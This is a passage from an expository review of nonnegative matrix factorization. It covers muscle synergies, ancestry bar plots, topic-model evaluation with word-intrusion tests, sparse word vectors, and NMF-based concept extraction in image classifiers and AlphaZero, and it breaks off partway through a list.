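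The experiment supports the names of particular signatures, not the whole catalog. Many signatures still have no known mechanism (*Mutational Signatures in Gastric Cancer and Their Clinical Implications*, 2023). The number of signatures also depends on how analysts extract them. Kucab and colleagues compared their results with a catalog of 30 signatures, but they obtained 196 when they analyzed 2,577 cancer genomes separately for each of 21 tissues. They expected some of these to be the same signature appearing in several tissues, so there may be fewer than 196 causes.

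### Muscle synergies

Researchers who study movement use electromyography (EMG) to record the electrical activity of many muscles at once. In the data matrix, each row is a muscle and each column is a moment or a direction of movement. NMF usually finds a few components, called synergies, that each combine several muscles in fixed proportions. Many researchers believe the nervous system controls each of these groups as a unit, and so needs only a few commands instead of one for every muscle.

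Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, argued that the same components can appear when every muscle acts separately. Suppose two muscles bend a joint and two others straighten it. Someone else moves the joint, and each muscle tenses only when the movement stretches it. Straightening the joint stretches the first two muscles, so the activity of the four muscles is (1,1,0,0), and bending it gives (0,0,1,1). These are the left and right parts from the four-pixel example, and NMF recovers them as its only exact answer. But the muscles in each pair act together because of how they attach to the joint, not because they share a command.

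The same thing happens in a real limb, because it has far fewer joints than muscles. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas attached the seven tendons of a dead person's index finger to motors, moved the fingertip, and recorded how far each tendon was pulled or released. They then calculated how active each muscle would have been if it had independently resisted stretching. Two components accounted for more than 80% of the variance in this simulated activity. In a computer model of a leg with 44 muscles, five components were enough to reach 80%, and the same five also worked for many other postures. Researchers had treated this kind of generalization as evidence that synergies come from the nervous system.

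Kutch and Valero-Cuevas also considered experiments in which people press in different directions with a fixed force. Many combinations of muscle activity can produce each force, but the task rules out most combinations. Even if the nervous system chose freely among the rest, two components would explain more than 80% of the variation for the finger, while a leg model with 14 muscles needed seven.

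They used PCA for these calculations, while many synergy studies use NMF. The percentages aren't directly comparable because NMF can't fit better than PCA with the same number of components. This difference still doesn't justify inferring neural control from a small number of components, since the example with four muscles works for NMF too.

In *The neural origin of muscle synergies*, Bizzi and Cheung (2013) replied with evidence from the nervous system. When researchers stimulated two places in a frog's spinal cord together, the resulting forces were equivalent to the sum of the separate forces in 83% of cases. One would expect this if the spinal cord contains units that combine by addition. In monkeys, stimulating the motor cortex produced muscle synergies that matched those from natural reaching and grasping. Frogs' movement synergies also persisted after surgeons cut the sensory nerves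 from the hind legs. Muscles can't respond reflexively to stretch without those nerves, so reflexes alone can't explain these synergies.

The evidence from stroke patients is harder to interpret. Synergies in the affected arm often resemble those in the healthy arm, which Bizzi and Cheung take as a sign that synergies originate below the damaged part of the brain. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas point out that the two arms also have similar mechanics, which could also explain the resemblance. But Bizzi and Cheung report that some synergies merge after a stroke, and merge more in patients with more severe impairment. This is hard to explain by the arm's mechanics, which stay much the same.

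Bizzi and Cheung also compare the seven components of the leg model with the four or five synergies found in walking and running. They reason that if mechanics allow seven, the nervous system may be responsible for the lower number. This is their weakest argument, because the model was of a foot held still while pressing, and they acknowledge they don't know whether walking would allow the same number.

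*Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* (2013) describes a different experiment, which used a virtual environment to change how muscle activity translated into force. People adapted more slowly when the change was incompatible with their synergies. This supports a neural explanation because it connects the synergies to how people learn, not only to how well the synergies fit a recording.

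Bizzi and Cheung accept that mechanics can make muscles appear to be linked, and they don't claim that all movement comes from synergies. Researchers still dispute which components of a particular recording come from neural groups. *Modularity in motor control* (2015) points out that the components also depend on which muscles are recorded. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas proposed having people produce forces in every direction and at every strength their limb can manage. The task would then no longer restrict the muscle combinations, so any remaining restriction would have to come from the nervous system. They warned that such an experiment might be too long or tiring. *Generalizability of muscle synergies in isometric force generation versus point-to-point reaching* (2023) favors a neural basis but grants that neither side's argument is easy to refute.

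### Ancestry proportions

Geneticists use the programs STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE to describe each person's DNA as a mixture of K ancestral populations. Each component lists how common different genetic variants were in one of these populations. A person's code lists the share of their ancestry from each population, so its entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. Geneticists usually display the codes as a bar plot, with one bar per person and one color per ancestral population.

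The method works well when populations did mix recently. In data from West Africans, Europeans and African Americans, STRUCTURE finds two ancestral populations, and African Americans have on average 18% of their ancestry from the European one. Historical knowledge supports this reading, because the two source populations were largely separate for tens of thousands of years before mixing in the last few hundred.

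The same colors can appear without any such mixing. Lawson, van Dorp and Falush (2018), in *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots*, simulated three histories, each with 13 populations. The three histories produced almost identical bar plots for the four populations of interest, P1 to P4.

| Simulated history | How P2 arose |
|---|---|
| Recent mixture | 50% from P1, 35% from P3 and 15% from P4 |
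| "Ghost" mixture | Half from P1 and half from an unsampled population related to P3 |
| Recent bottleneck | P2 split from P1, which later shrank sharply |

P2 is a mixture of P1, P3 and P4 only in the first history, although the plot suggests this in each case. ADMIXTURE can represent an unsampled population only as a new component or as a mixture of the existing ones, and here it used a mixture. In the third history, P1 changed by chance during the bottleneck because only a few people passed on their genes. ADMIXTURE approximated this by giving P1 more of one ancestral component than P2, and filled the rest of P2's bars with components from P2's next closest relatives.

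To detect such errors, Lawson and colleagues developed a check called badMIXTURE. Another program first finds who else in the sample is most closely related to each person at each stretch of the genome. This gives every person a "palette", the share of the genome that best matches each population. badMIXTURE keeps the ancestry proportions from the bar plot fixed and finds the ancestral palettes that, mixed in those proportions, best reproduce everyone's palette. It then examines the residuals, the differences between the real and reconstructed palettes.

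The residuals can distinguish a recent mixture, the first history, from the other two. In a recent mixture, a person from P2 has the same ancestral source as a person from P1 at 50% of places in the genome. Two people from P2 have the same source at only 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.395, or about 40%, so they needn't be especially closely related to each other. In the other two histories, people from P2 match each other much more often than the mixture predicts, which produces a clear pattern in the residuals that a true recent mixture doesn't.

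Among the Ari of Ethiopia, blacksmiths appeared in ADMIXTURE plots as a pure population and farmers as a mixture, and two research teams tentatively concluded that the groups had different origins. A third team used simulations and other methods and found that the two groups had split from a common population. The blacksmiths then went through a bottleneck, probably because their neighbors marginalized them. Lawson and colleagues found a strong pattern in the residuals for these data, which would have shown the earlier teams that the model fit poorly.

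The choice of people to sample can be just as misleading. In one dataset made up mostly of Melanesians, with some East Asians and the French as the only European population, STRUCTURE represented the French as a mixture of East Asians and Melanesians for every K from 2 to 9. The French got their own component only when K reached 10. *GENOVIS* (2026), which describes a package for drawing bar plots, notes that mixed colors in the plots can suggest gene flow or recent mixing. The three simulations show why this reasonable hypothesis needs a separate test.

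### How the outside evidence differed

Armstrong could check every component because he had made the boxes. Kucab and colleagues came closest to this with natural data by applying the suspected causes to cells that were not used in the factorization. Their test could also fail, as it did for temozolomide.

The stimulation experiments on muscles also manipulate a suspected cause. They show that animals have neural groups, but they don't establish that a component from a particular human recording is such a group. Establishing that requires ruling out the limb and the task as the component's source, since they can produce the same components.

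badMIXTURE brings in no new experiment or historical record. It uses information from the same genomes that the bar plot leaves out, so it is better at rejecting a history than at confirming one. A clear pattern in the residuals counts against a simple recent mixture, but residuals without a pattern might also fit some history that nobody has simulated, and with few genetic markers the pattern may be too faint to see.

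## From 2009: topics and word vectors tested on human readers

A topic learned from word counts contains one number for every word in the vocabulary, which is too many to read. Morstatter and Liu point out that a topic is formally a probability distribution over words, but that researchers usually treat it as a list of the most probable ones. Lee and Seung presented their encyclopedia topics this way in 1999. A reader looks at the top eight or ten words and names the topic after a subject that connects them.

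But people are good at finding connections and overlooking words that don't fit, so a few convincing lists are weak evidence that a method produces topics people can understand.

### Finding the word that doesn't belong

In 2009, *Reading Tea Leaves* by Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced the word-intrusion task, which turned this kind of reading into a test with right and wrong answers. A reader sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order. The intruder has a low probability in this topic but a high probability in another, so it doesn't stand out just by being rare.

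Suppose the six words are "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow". Most people pick "apple" because the others are all animals. If the words are "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", people have to guess, and on average one in six will find the intruder. A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of readers who find the intruder.

Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judged each item. One topic from *New York Times* articles included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's top words. At most one worker could have found the real intruder, so the precision was at most 0.125. Someone skimming the list would probably have named the topic "lawmaking" and ignored "taxis".

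The second task, topic intrusion, tests the codes instead of the components. A reader sees a document's title and first few sentences along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three have the highest weights in that document, and the fourth, the intruder, is chosen at random from those with low weights. The score is the logarithm of the intruder's weight minus the logarithm of the weight of the topic the reader picked as the intruder. A correct pick scores zero. If the intruder has a weight of 1% and the reader picks a topic with a weight of 20%, the score is about −3.

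Readers largely agreed with the model about the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance. They agreed with it much less about the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

### Better fit without clearer topics

Chang and colleagues compared three models that treat a document as a mixture of topics. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumption about which mixtures are likely. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that the topics' shares of a document are nearly independent, while the correlated topic model (CTM) can represent topics that tend to occur together. The researchers trained each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper nouns because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge.

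At the time, researchers usually compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words of documents it wasn't trained on. CTM usually did best on this measure, but it did worst on both tasks. LDA usually did best on word intrusion. Models with higher likelihood tended to have lower precision.

The differences in likelihood were small. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, CTM gave each unseen word about 4% more probability on average than LDA did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that likelihood can't replace human judgment than it is that improving the fit makes topics worse. The test may also have been harder for CTM because it learns topics that are related to one another. An intruder could come from a closely related topic and be difficult to spot even if both topics were clear.

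Readers who find the intruder see that the other five words belong together, but they may name the group differently. One may think of "animals" and another of "farm animals". In *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, Doogan and Buntine set a stricter standard, calling a topic interpretable if people can label it easily and give it similar labels. They also object that the usual automatic scores imitate human tests that differ from how people use topics in practice. A historian who uses a topic to select newspaper articles, for example, needs the articles to be about the subject that the top words suggest. Word intrusion doesn't check this, and topic intrusion checks it only roughly, by asking readers to reject one topic out of four.

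### Where nonnegative factorization stood

Chang and colleagues didn't include NMF, although pLSI has a direct mathematical link to the form of NMF that uses Lee and Seung's 1999 Poisson objective. *Exploring Topic Coherence over many models and many topics* (Stevens, Kegelmeyer and colleagues, 2012) compared LDA with the squared-error version of NMF and with singular value decomposition (SVD), which amounts to PCA without centering. The comparison used 92,600 *New York Times* articles and up to 500 topics.

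They recruited no new readers. Instead, they used two automatic coherence scores that earlier studies had found to match human ratings of LDA topics. Both scores add up a number for each pair of top words. In the UMass score, the number for words a and b is

log[(D(a,b) + ε) / D(b)]

where D(a,b) is the number of documents that contain both words, D(b) is the number that contain b, and ε is a small constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero.

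The choice of ε turned out to matter a great deal, because a tiny ε penalizes pairs that never occur together much more heavily. Suppose b occurs in 1,000 documents. If a occurs in 100 of them, the pair scores −2.3. If a occurs in none of them, the pair scores −6.9 with the customary ε of 1, but −34.5 with an ε of 10⁻¹².

With ε set to 1, NMF and LDA had about the same average coherence. With the tiny value, NMF's average fell sharply as the number of topics grew. One of its poor topics combined "buzzards", "groundhog", "hoof", "pruning" and "wheelbarrow". The most coherent tenth of NMF's topics remained as good as LDA's, so the fall came from the many poor topics that NMF added after roughly the first hundred. The best few components can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of a large set.

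SVD had the least coherent topics, but a classifier predicted an article's newspaper section slightly more accurately from SVD's topic weights than from those of the other methods. SVD also came closest to human ratings on the larger of two word-similarity tests. Components can be useful together even if people can't make sense of them individually, much as Coates and Ng had found with image patches.

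### When coherence scores and readers disagree

Researchers later adopted normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) as the standard coherence score. For two words it is

log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] / (−log P(a,b))

where P(a) is the share of short stretches of text that contain a, and P(a,b) is the share that contain both words. The texts usually come from a large reference collection. The score is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they only ever occur together.

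It can favor specialized vocabulary. If two common words each occur in 1% of the stretches, and half of each word's occurrences are alongside the other, they score 0.74. Two words that are a hundred times rarer but overlap just as much score 0.86, although fewer readers may know what they mean.

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) shows the same tendency in real topics. An LDA topic with the words "tropical", "storm", "hurricane", "cyclone" and "depression" scored 0.394, while a topic from a neural network with the words "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae" scored 0.456. The second list is coherent to someone who studies fungi, but other readers may not recognize many of the words.

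By then, neural topic models had largely taken over, and researchers relied on automatic scores to evaluate them. Hoyle and colleagues surveyed forty papers on such models, all of which claimed better topics, and found that none included a human evaluation of coherence. About three in four didn't explicitly name the reference collection used. Other researchers still judged topics by eye. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization*, trained a neural network with a penalty on negative connection weights and described the themes it found in text as "qualitatively interpretable".

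Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, using word intrusion and direct ratings. The automatic scores ranked one model above the others in cases where human judgments did not. Earlier studies had validated these scores against human judgments on older models, but the agreement didn't hold for models that produced different kinds of topics.

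In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) found a sharper disagreement in a comparison that did include NMF. They trained six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students then looked for an intruder among five words, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Top2Vec, which groups documents by learned vectors, had the highest automatic coherence, from 0.72 to 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but the lowest human accuracy, 69%. BERTopic, another method based on learned vectors, had a coherence of only 0.52 to 0.62 but an accuracy of 90%. NMF was in between on both measures. The ranking of the models is uncertain, because the students judged only 330 items in total and the error margins were wide.

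Prouteau and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each intruder was to the topic's top words. Readers did slightly worse when the intruder was more similar (a correlation of −0.145), so one model can score higher than another partly because its intruders were easier. Adjusting for this lowered BERTopic's accuracy by only 1.35 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged, but the adjustment could matter more when models' scores are closer.

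Human tests are so expensive that one evaluation described in *ProxAnn* (2025), with at least four people per topic, covered only eight of each model's fifty topics. Some researchers now use a language model instead. In *S2WTM* (2025), GPT-4 rated topics and looked for intruders, and *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) combines several such automatic judgments into one framework. A language model may recognize "basidia" and "hyphae" more readily than most people, so its success at finding intruders needs checking against the readers it is meant to represent, as NPMI did.

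### Topics that change between runs

A topic that every reader understands may still disappear when the analyst reruns the program from a different random start. In *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017) ran NMF and LDA 100 times each on ten collections of text. They set the number of topics to the number of categories people had assigned to the documents.

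To compare two runs, they paired up the most similar topics and, for each pair, divided the number of words shared by the two top-ten lists by the number of distinct words across both. In one run on *New York Times* articles from 2003, NMF's sports topic included "yankees", "games" and "players". In another, "knicks", "jets" and "giants" replaced them. The two lists shared seven of thirteen distinct words, for a stability of 0.54. A reader would call both topics "sports" but might think the first was partly about baseball.

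Averaged over all topics and pairs of runs, NMF's stability ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 across the ten collections, and LDA's from 0.53 to 0.86. Belford and colleagues then replaced NMF's random starting values with values calculated from the SVD of the data. The table shows how this affected its stability on four of the collections. It also shows how well grouping the documents by their strongest topic matched the human categories, on a scale from 0 to 1.

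| Collection | Stability, random start | Stability, SVD start | Match, random start | Match, SVD start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Irish Times*, 2013 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| *New York Times*, 1999 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| *New York Times*, 2003 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The SVD start made the topics perfectly repeatable on three of these collections, but on both *New York Times* collections they matched the human categories slightly less well than before. Belford and colleagues warn of "redundant stability", which any fixed set of arbitrary starting values would also produce.

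Their remedy runs NMF 100 times, each time on a different nine-tenths of the documents, then applies NMF once more to all the resulting topics together. This raised stability on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussions, to 0.93. It took about 25 minutes instead of 14 seconds, and the match with the human categories was 0.48, about the same as before. The final topics do at least have to recur when the data and the starting point change.

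On all ten collections, NMF's topics had higher average NPMI than LDA's. The apparent conflict with Stevens and colleagues may come from the number of topics, since Belford and colleagues used no more than 20 and the decline that Stevens and colleagues reported began at around 100. The two studies also used different coherence scores and prepared the word counts differently.

### Word vectors with readable dimensions

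Researchers also used intrusion tests on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent individual words. Programs such as word2vec (2013) learn these vectors from large collections of text and give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The vectors work well for comparing words, but readers can make little sense of the individual dimensions.

The cause is the rotation problem again. Comparisons between words depend on the dot products of their vectors, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together. Suppose "cat" is (1,0) and "castle" is (0,1). After a rotation of 45 degrees they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The words are as dissimilar as before, but both now have a high value on the second dimension. A reader who saw them at the top of that dimension's list would find nothing they have in common.

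In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell proposed nonnegative sparse embedding, which applies sparse coding to a table of word statistics with one column per word. In the notation X ≈ WH, it minimizes

‖X − WH‖² + λ × (sum of all the weights in H)

while requiring every weight to be zero or more and limiting the length of each component. This is a semi-NMF with a sparsity penalty, since the components themselves may contain negative numbers. Each word's code becomes its new vector. To interpret a dimension, a reader lists the words with the largest weights on it, as with a topic. Because no weight is negative, there is no second group of words at the opposite end to explain.

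Manaal Faruqui and colleagues (2015) took word vectors learned by other programs and recoded them with an overcomplete dictionary. Their objective sums the reconstruction error, a sparsity penalty and a penalty on the size of the components. In one version, they also required the components and weights to be nonnegative, then replaced every positive weight with 1, so that a word's vector lists which properties the word has but not how strongly it has them.

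SPINE, which Anant Subramanian and colleagues published in 2018, replaced the search for each code with a small neural network, an autoencoder, that computes the code in one pass and then rebuilds the original vector. All the weights in the code lie between 0 and 1. One penalty applies when a dimension's average weight across the vocabulary exceeds a target. Another adds h(1 − h) for each weight h, which is 0.25 when h is ½ and zero when h is 0 or 1, so it pushes each word to be clearly in or out of a dimension.

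All three studies gave readers the top words of a dimension plus an intruder, a word that had to rank high on another dimension. Readers found the intruder more often with the sparse vectors than with ordinary dense ones. This is good evidence that sparsity and nonnegativity produce groups of words that people recognize. But some of the improvement could come from easier intruders, since an intruder may stand out more if the dimension it comes from has a clear theme.

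### Several senses in one vector

A word like "bank" has only one vector, although it can refer to a business or to the side of a river. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses:

v(bank) ≈ a × v(bank as a business) + b × v(bank of a river)

This makes sense because the vector summarizes all the contexts in which the word occurs, and those contexts come from both senses.

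Many different sets of parts would add up to the same vector, so Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring all words to share one dictionary. If "loan" and "mortgage" also need a component for finance, reusing it for "bank" keeps the dictionary smaller than adding a new one. Using sparse coding, they found about 2,000 components and could approximate each word's vector by combining only a few of them. They called these components "discourse atoms" because each corresponds to a subject that people write about. A reader can identify an atom by the words whose vectors are closest to it.

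To test the atoms, Arora and colleagues gave both people and the algorithm a word and a list of possible senses, some of which belonged to other words. The algorithm picked out the right senses about as well as non-native English speakers did. This is a harder test than word intrusion because the correct answers come from human knowledge of the word's meaning, not from the model. It doesn't establish that there are 2,000 real subjects of discourse, since the researchers chose the size of the dictionary, and a larger or smaller one could split or merge the senses.

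Language processing now rarely relies on a single vector per word. Current language models compute new activations each time a word occurs, so "bank" has different activations in a sentence about loans than in one about a river. Researchers therefore decompose these activations, mostly with sparse autoencoders. Like SPINE, these autoencoders compute a nonnegative code in one pass, but each code describes a word in a particular sentence rather than the word in general.

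## From 2018: nonnegative factors of image and chess networks

Researchers decomposed the activations of image networks before those of language models, and in 2018 two groups published ways of decomposing image networks' activations with NMF. Both groups studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position of an image. Each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one detector responds at each position. A deep layer might have 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels.

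NMF suits many of these networks because they use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which prevents activations from being negative. A unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then ReLU keeps the result if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise.

This makes NMF possible, but it's a weaker justification than the physical one Paatero and Tapper had for pollution sources. The next layer multiplies the activations by weights of either sign, so one feature can cancel another. Nonnegative activations don't imply that the network builds them only by adding parts.

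### From activations to a heat map

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, treated every position in an image as a separate data point. Each position is one column of X in X ≈ WH, with one entry per channel, so ten images with 14 × 14 positions each give 1,960 columns. NMF then finds components, which are combinations of channels, and a code for each position.

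Suppose a tiny image has four positions and three channels, and the components are A = (2,1,0) and B = (0,0,3).

| Position | Channel values | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (2,1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (2,1,3) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0,0,3) | 0 | 1 |

Putting the weights back in their original positions gives a map for A that is bright at the first three positions and a map for B that is bright at the last two. For a real image, Collins and colleagues enlarge each map to the size of the picture and display it as a heat map.

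The factorization doesn't depend on how the positions are arranged. Shuffling the columns of X would shuffle the codes in the same way and leave the components unchanged. NMF therefore doesn't force a heat map to cover one connected region, such as an elephant's head. The network contributes to this connectedness because neighboring positions respond to overlapping patches of the picture.

### Comparing components with labeled parts

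Collins and colleagues applied the method to VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs. They used five sets of photographs, each showing a single subject on one occasion. With one component, the heat map for a gymnast covered most of her body. Two components separated her midsection from her limbs, three distinguished her arms from her legs, and four also picked out the beam.

The components followed her legs from one pose to another. Lee and Seung had expected NMF to have difficulty with moving limbs when applied to pixels. Here the network had already learned to respond similarly to legs in different poses, so NMF only had to group the network's channels.

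To measure how well components matched parts, the researchers outlined the parts by hand. They kept roughly the brightest quarter of each component's heat maps across a set, and labeled the component with every part that was at least half covered by this area. The score is the area shared by the component and its labeled parts, divided by the total area they cover together. If a component covers 100 pixels, its labeled part covers 80, and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 50%.

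The table shows the results for four of the sets with three components each.

| Subject | Labels and scores |
|---|---|
| Elephants | back and head 46%, torso 25%, leg 21% |
| Taj Mahal | building 45%, dome 40%, tower 13% |
| Pyramids | pyramid 55%, animal 36%, background 27% |
| Gymnast | torso and waist 38%, leg 33%, arm and head 22% |

The scoring penalizes small parts. The bright area always takes up about a quarter of the pictures, so a part that fills 5% of them can't score above 20%, even if the component covers it completely. But the labeling is lenient, because a component that covers an arm and a head gets the label "arm and head" instead of counting as a failure to separate them.

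Collins and colleagues also compared a single component with methods designed to outline whole objects, and described the results as comparable. After a step that sharpened the outlines, their method scored 76% on the elephants, where three other methods scored between 43% and 75%. On the gymnast, it scored 52%, and the only competing method scored 94%.

A test on more varied photographs of cows and horses is more convincing. The researchers named three components for each animal after looking at only five of about 140 images. For cows, the components scored 41% on heads, 59% on necks and torsos, and 22% on legs. A model trained on labeled parts scored 42%, 61% and 31%. The horse components matched their names less well, with the head component scoring 29%, compared with 47% for the trained model.

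The results also depended on the analyst's choices. Three to five components usually matched the labeled parts best. The match varied considerably between groups of layers in VGG-19 and was distinctly worse in another network, ResNet-101. With three components for motorbikes, two got the label "wheel", one covering the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. With four, a component for people appeared, because 60% of the motorbike photographs include a person. There is no reason to treat any of these numbers of components as the number of parts the network represents.

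### Groups of neurons for one image

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used NMF to make a layer small enough for a person to inspect. A layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet can have tens of thousands of neurons, counting each channel at each position separately. NMF reduced these to a few groups. The researchers used synthetic images designed to activate the network strongly to illustrate what it detects, and estimated how much a group contributed to each possible classification.

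They calculated new groups for every image and noted that reusing the groups on another image wouldn't work well. Each group therefore summarizes part of the network's response to a single image. Collins and colleagues used the same components for a whole set of images, so they could check whether a component's name that fit one image also fit the others.

Olah and colleagues reported that NMF described the activations less efficiently than a factorization without the nonnegativity constraint, but that its groups seemed more independent and meaningful. They based this on experience and did not report a test with users.

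They also cautioned against replacing the pictures with words. GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, which respond to slightly different lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings, so calling them all "floppy ear" hides the differences. Some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. NMF can place such a neuron in two components, just as it placed the word "lead" in two topics, but it isn't guaranteed to separate the two meanings.

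### Crops, sub-concepts and importance

A heat map shows where a component is active, but not whether the network uses it. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) combines NMF with a way to test this. The method starts with all the images the network assigns to one class, including those it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the network, not the correct labels.

CRAFT cuts these images into crops and runs each crop through the network up to a chosen layer. It averages each channel over all positions in the crop, which gives one column of X per crop. NMF then finds the components. A person names each component by looking at the crops with the largest weights on it. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues interpreted the components as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

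Some components are hard to name because they mix several concepts. One reason is that a classifier's late layers give images of the same class similar activations, which makes the classes easier to separate but blurs differences within them. To split a mixed component, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest weights on it and factorizes their activations from an earlier layer. The new components may separate the concepts that the late layer merged.

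To estimate how much each component matters, CRAFT multiplies each component's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the new weights, and runs the rest of the network. It repeats this many times. A component's importance is its total Sobol index, which is the average variance in the output when only that component's multiplier changes, divided by the output's total variance.

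Suppose a and b are the multipliers of two components. If the output is 3a + b, the first component has an importance of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the output is a × b, neither component has any effect without the other, and each has an importance of 4/7, or about 0.57. These add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the components.

Fel and colleagues checked this measure by removing components in order of importance. The network's score for the class fell faster than when they ranked the components by an older measure based on the slope of the output. Claiming that a network uses a component requires this kind of evidence. But the network receives rebuilt activations during the test, so the results don't measure the effect of anything NMF failed to capture.

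The method can also suggest why a network made a mistake. ResNet50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential components appeared to be dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. This explanation is plausible, but "ski pants" is someone's name for a group of crops, and a network that responds to any thick, pale fabric could produce the same group.

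### Do the components help people?

Fel and colleagues also tested whether these explanations help people predict what a network will do. Participants saw images with the network's decision and an explanation for each, then predicted its decisions on new images without explanations. The table shows their accuracy in percent, averaged over three sessions. ACE is an earlier method that finds concepts by applying k-means to the activations of image segments.

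| Task | No explanation | Best ordinary heat map | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6 | 82.5 | 71.0 | 94.5 |
| Types of leaves | 75.2 | 85.0 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 59.9 | 60.0 | 47.0 | 52.2 |

CRAFT helped a great deal with huskies and wolves, where the task was to find a bias in the network. On leaves, it was only about a point better than the best ordinary heat map. On foxes, where the task was to understand complex failures, people who saw its explanations did worse than those who saw none, and not much better than guessing.

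The full version of CRAFT also shows where each component occurs in a particular image. Without these maps, accuracy on huskies and wolves was 84.8%, close to the 82.5% with the best ordinary heat map. Much of CRAFT's advantage on this task therefore came from combining named components with their locations.

In a separate experiment, 36 machine learning experts and 37 other volunteers looked for an intruder among five crops. Four crops came from one component and the fifth from another component of the same class, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The experts found the intruder 70% of the time and the non-experts 61%. For the components that CRAFT had extracted again from an earlier layer, these figures rose to 75% and 67%, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the non-experts.

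The volunteers also saw a crop that belonged to both an original component and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two suited it better. Both groups of volunteers chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence than the intruder test, because a narrower set of similar crops has an advantage however it was selected.

### What each method gives up

In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF and measured the tradeoffs these methods make. On ResNet50, PCA fit best but changed the most between subsets of the images. The table gives the results for another classifier, EfficientNetV2. Lower values are better in every column except the one for zeros. The last column shows how far the reconstructed activations are from the nearest real ones.

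| Method | Relative error | Zeros in the codes | Instability | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.60 | 0% | 0.41 | 2.44 |
| k-means | 0.72 | 95% | 0.07 | 1.76 |
| NMF | 0.63 | 68% | 0.17 | 1.98 |

K-means can't describe an image as a combination of features such as fur and grass, but its reconstructions stay close to real activations because each is an average of similar ones. PCA can combine components, but may produce negative values, which a ReLU layer can't output. NMF can combine components without producing negative values, and it fits the activations nearly as well as PCA.

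Fel and colleagues call NMF a promising middle ground. The measurements support this for fit, sparsity and stability, but none involved asking people what the components meant. For that, the comparison relies on example images and earlier user studies.

The codes also weren't very sparse. Since k-means uses one component per image and 95% of its weights are zero, there must have been about 20 components. On EfficientNetV2, NMF used six or seven of them for a typical image. On ResNet50, only 44% of NMF's weights were zero, so it used about eleven.

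This matters because people usually name a component after looking only at the images or crops with the largest weights. On ResNet50, an average component had a nonzero weight on more than half of the images in a class. If the strongest examples all show a rabbit's ear, the name "ear" may still be a poor description of what the component adds to the other images. To check, someone would also have to look at examples with small and medium weights.

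CRAFT acknowledges that choosing names this way can lead to confirmation bias. It also notes that NMF is not guaranteed to have a unique solution here, though the results varied little between runs.

### Components of a chess network

Image classifiers learn from photographs people took and labels people chose, so it may not be surprising that some of their components correspond to familiar concepts. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero offers a different test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied NMF to its network as part of a broader study of what it had learned.

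The network has 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs an 8 × 8 grid with 256 channels of nonnegative activations. McGrath and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 inputs and treated each square as a data point, which gave 640,000 columns of 256 numbers per block. They extracted 36 components from every block, or 720 in total, and displayed each component's weights on a chessboard.

Some components were easy to describe in terms of chess:

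- In the first block, one component marked squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away and toward the upper right. Similar components in later blocks covered longer moves, and others tracked the opponent's diagonal moves.
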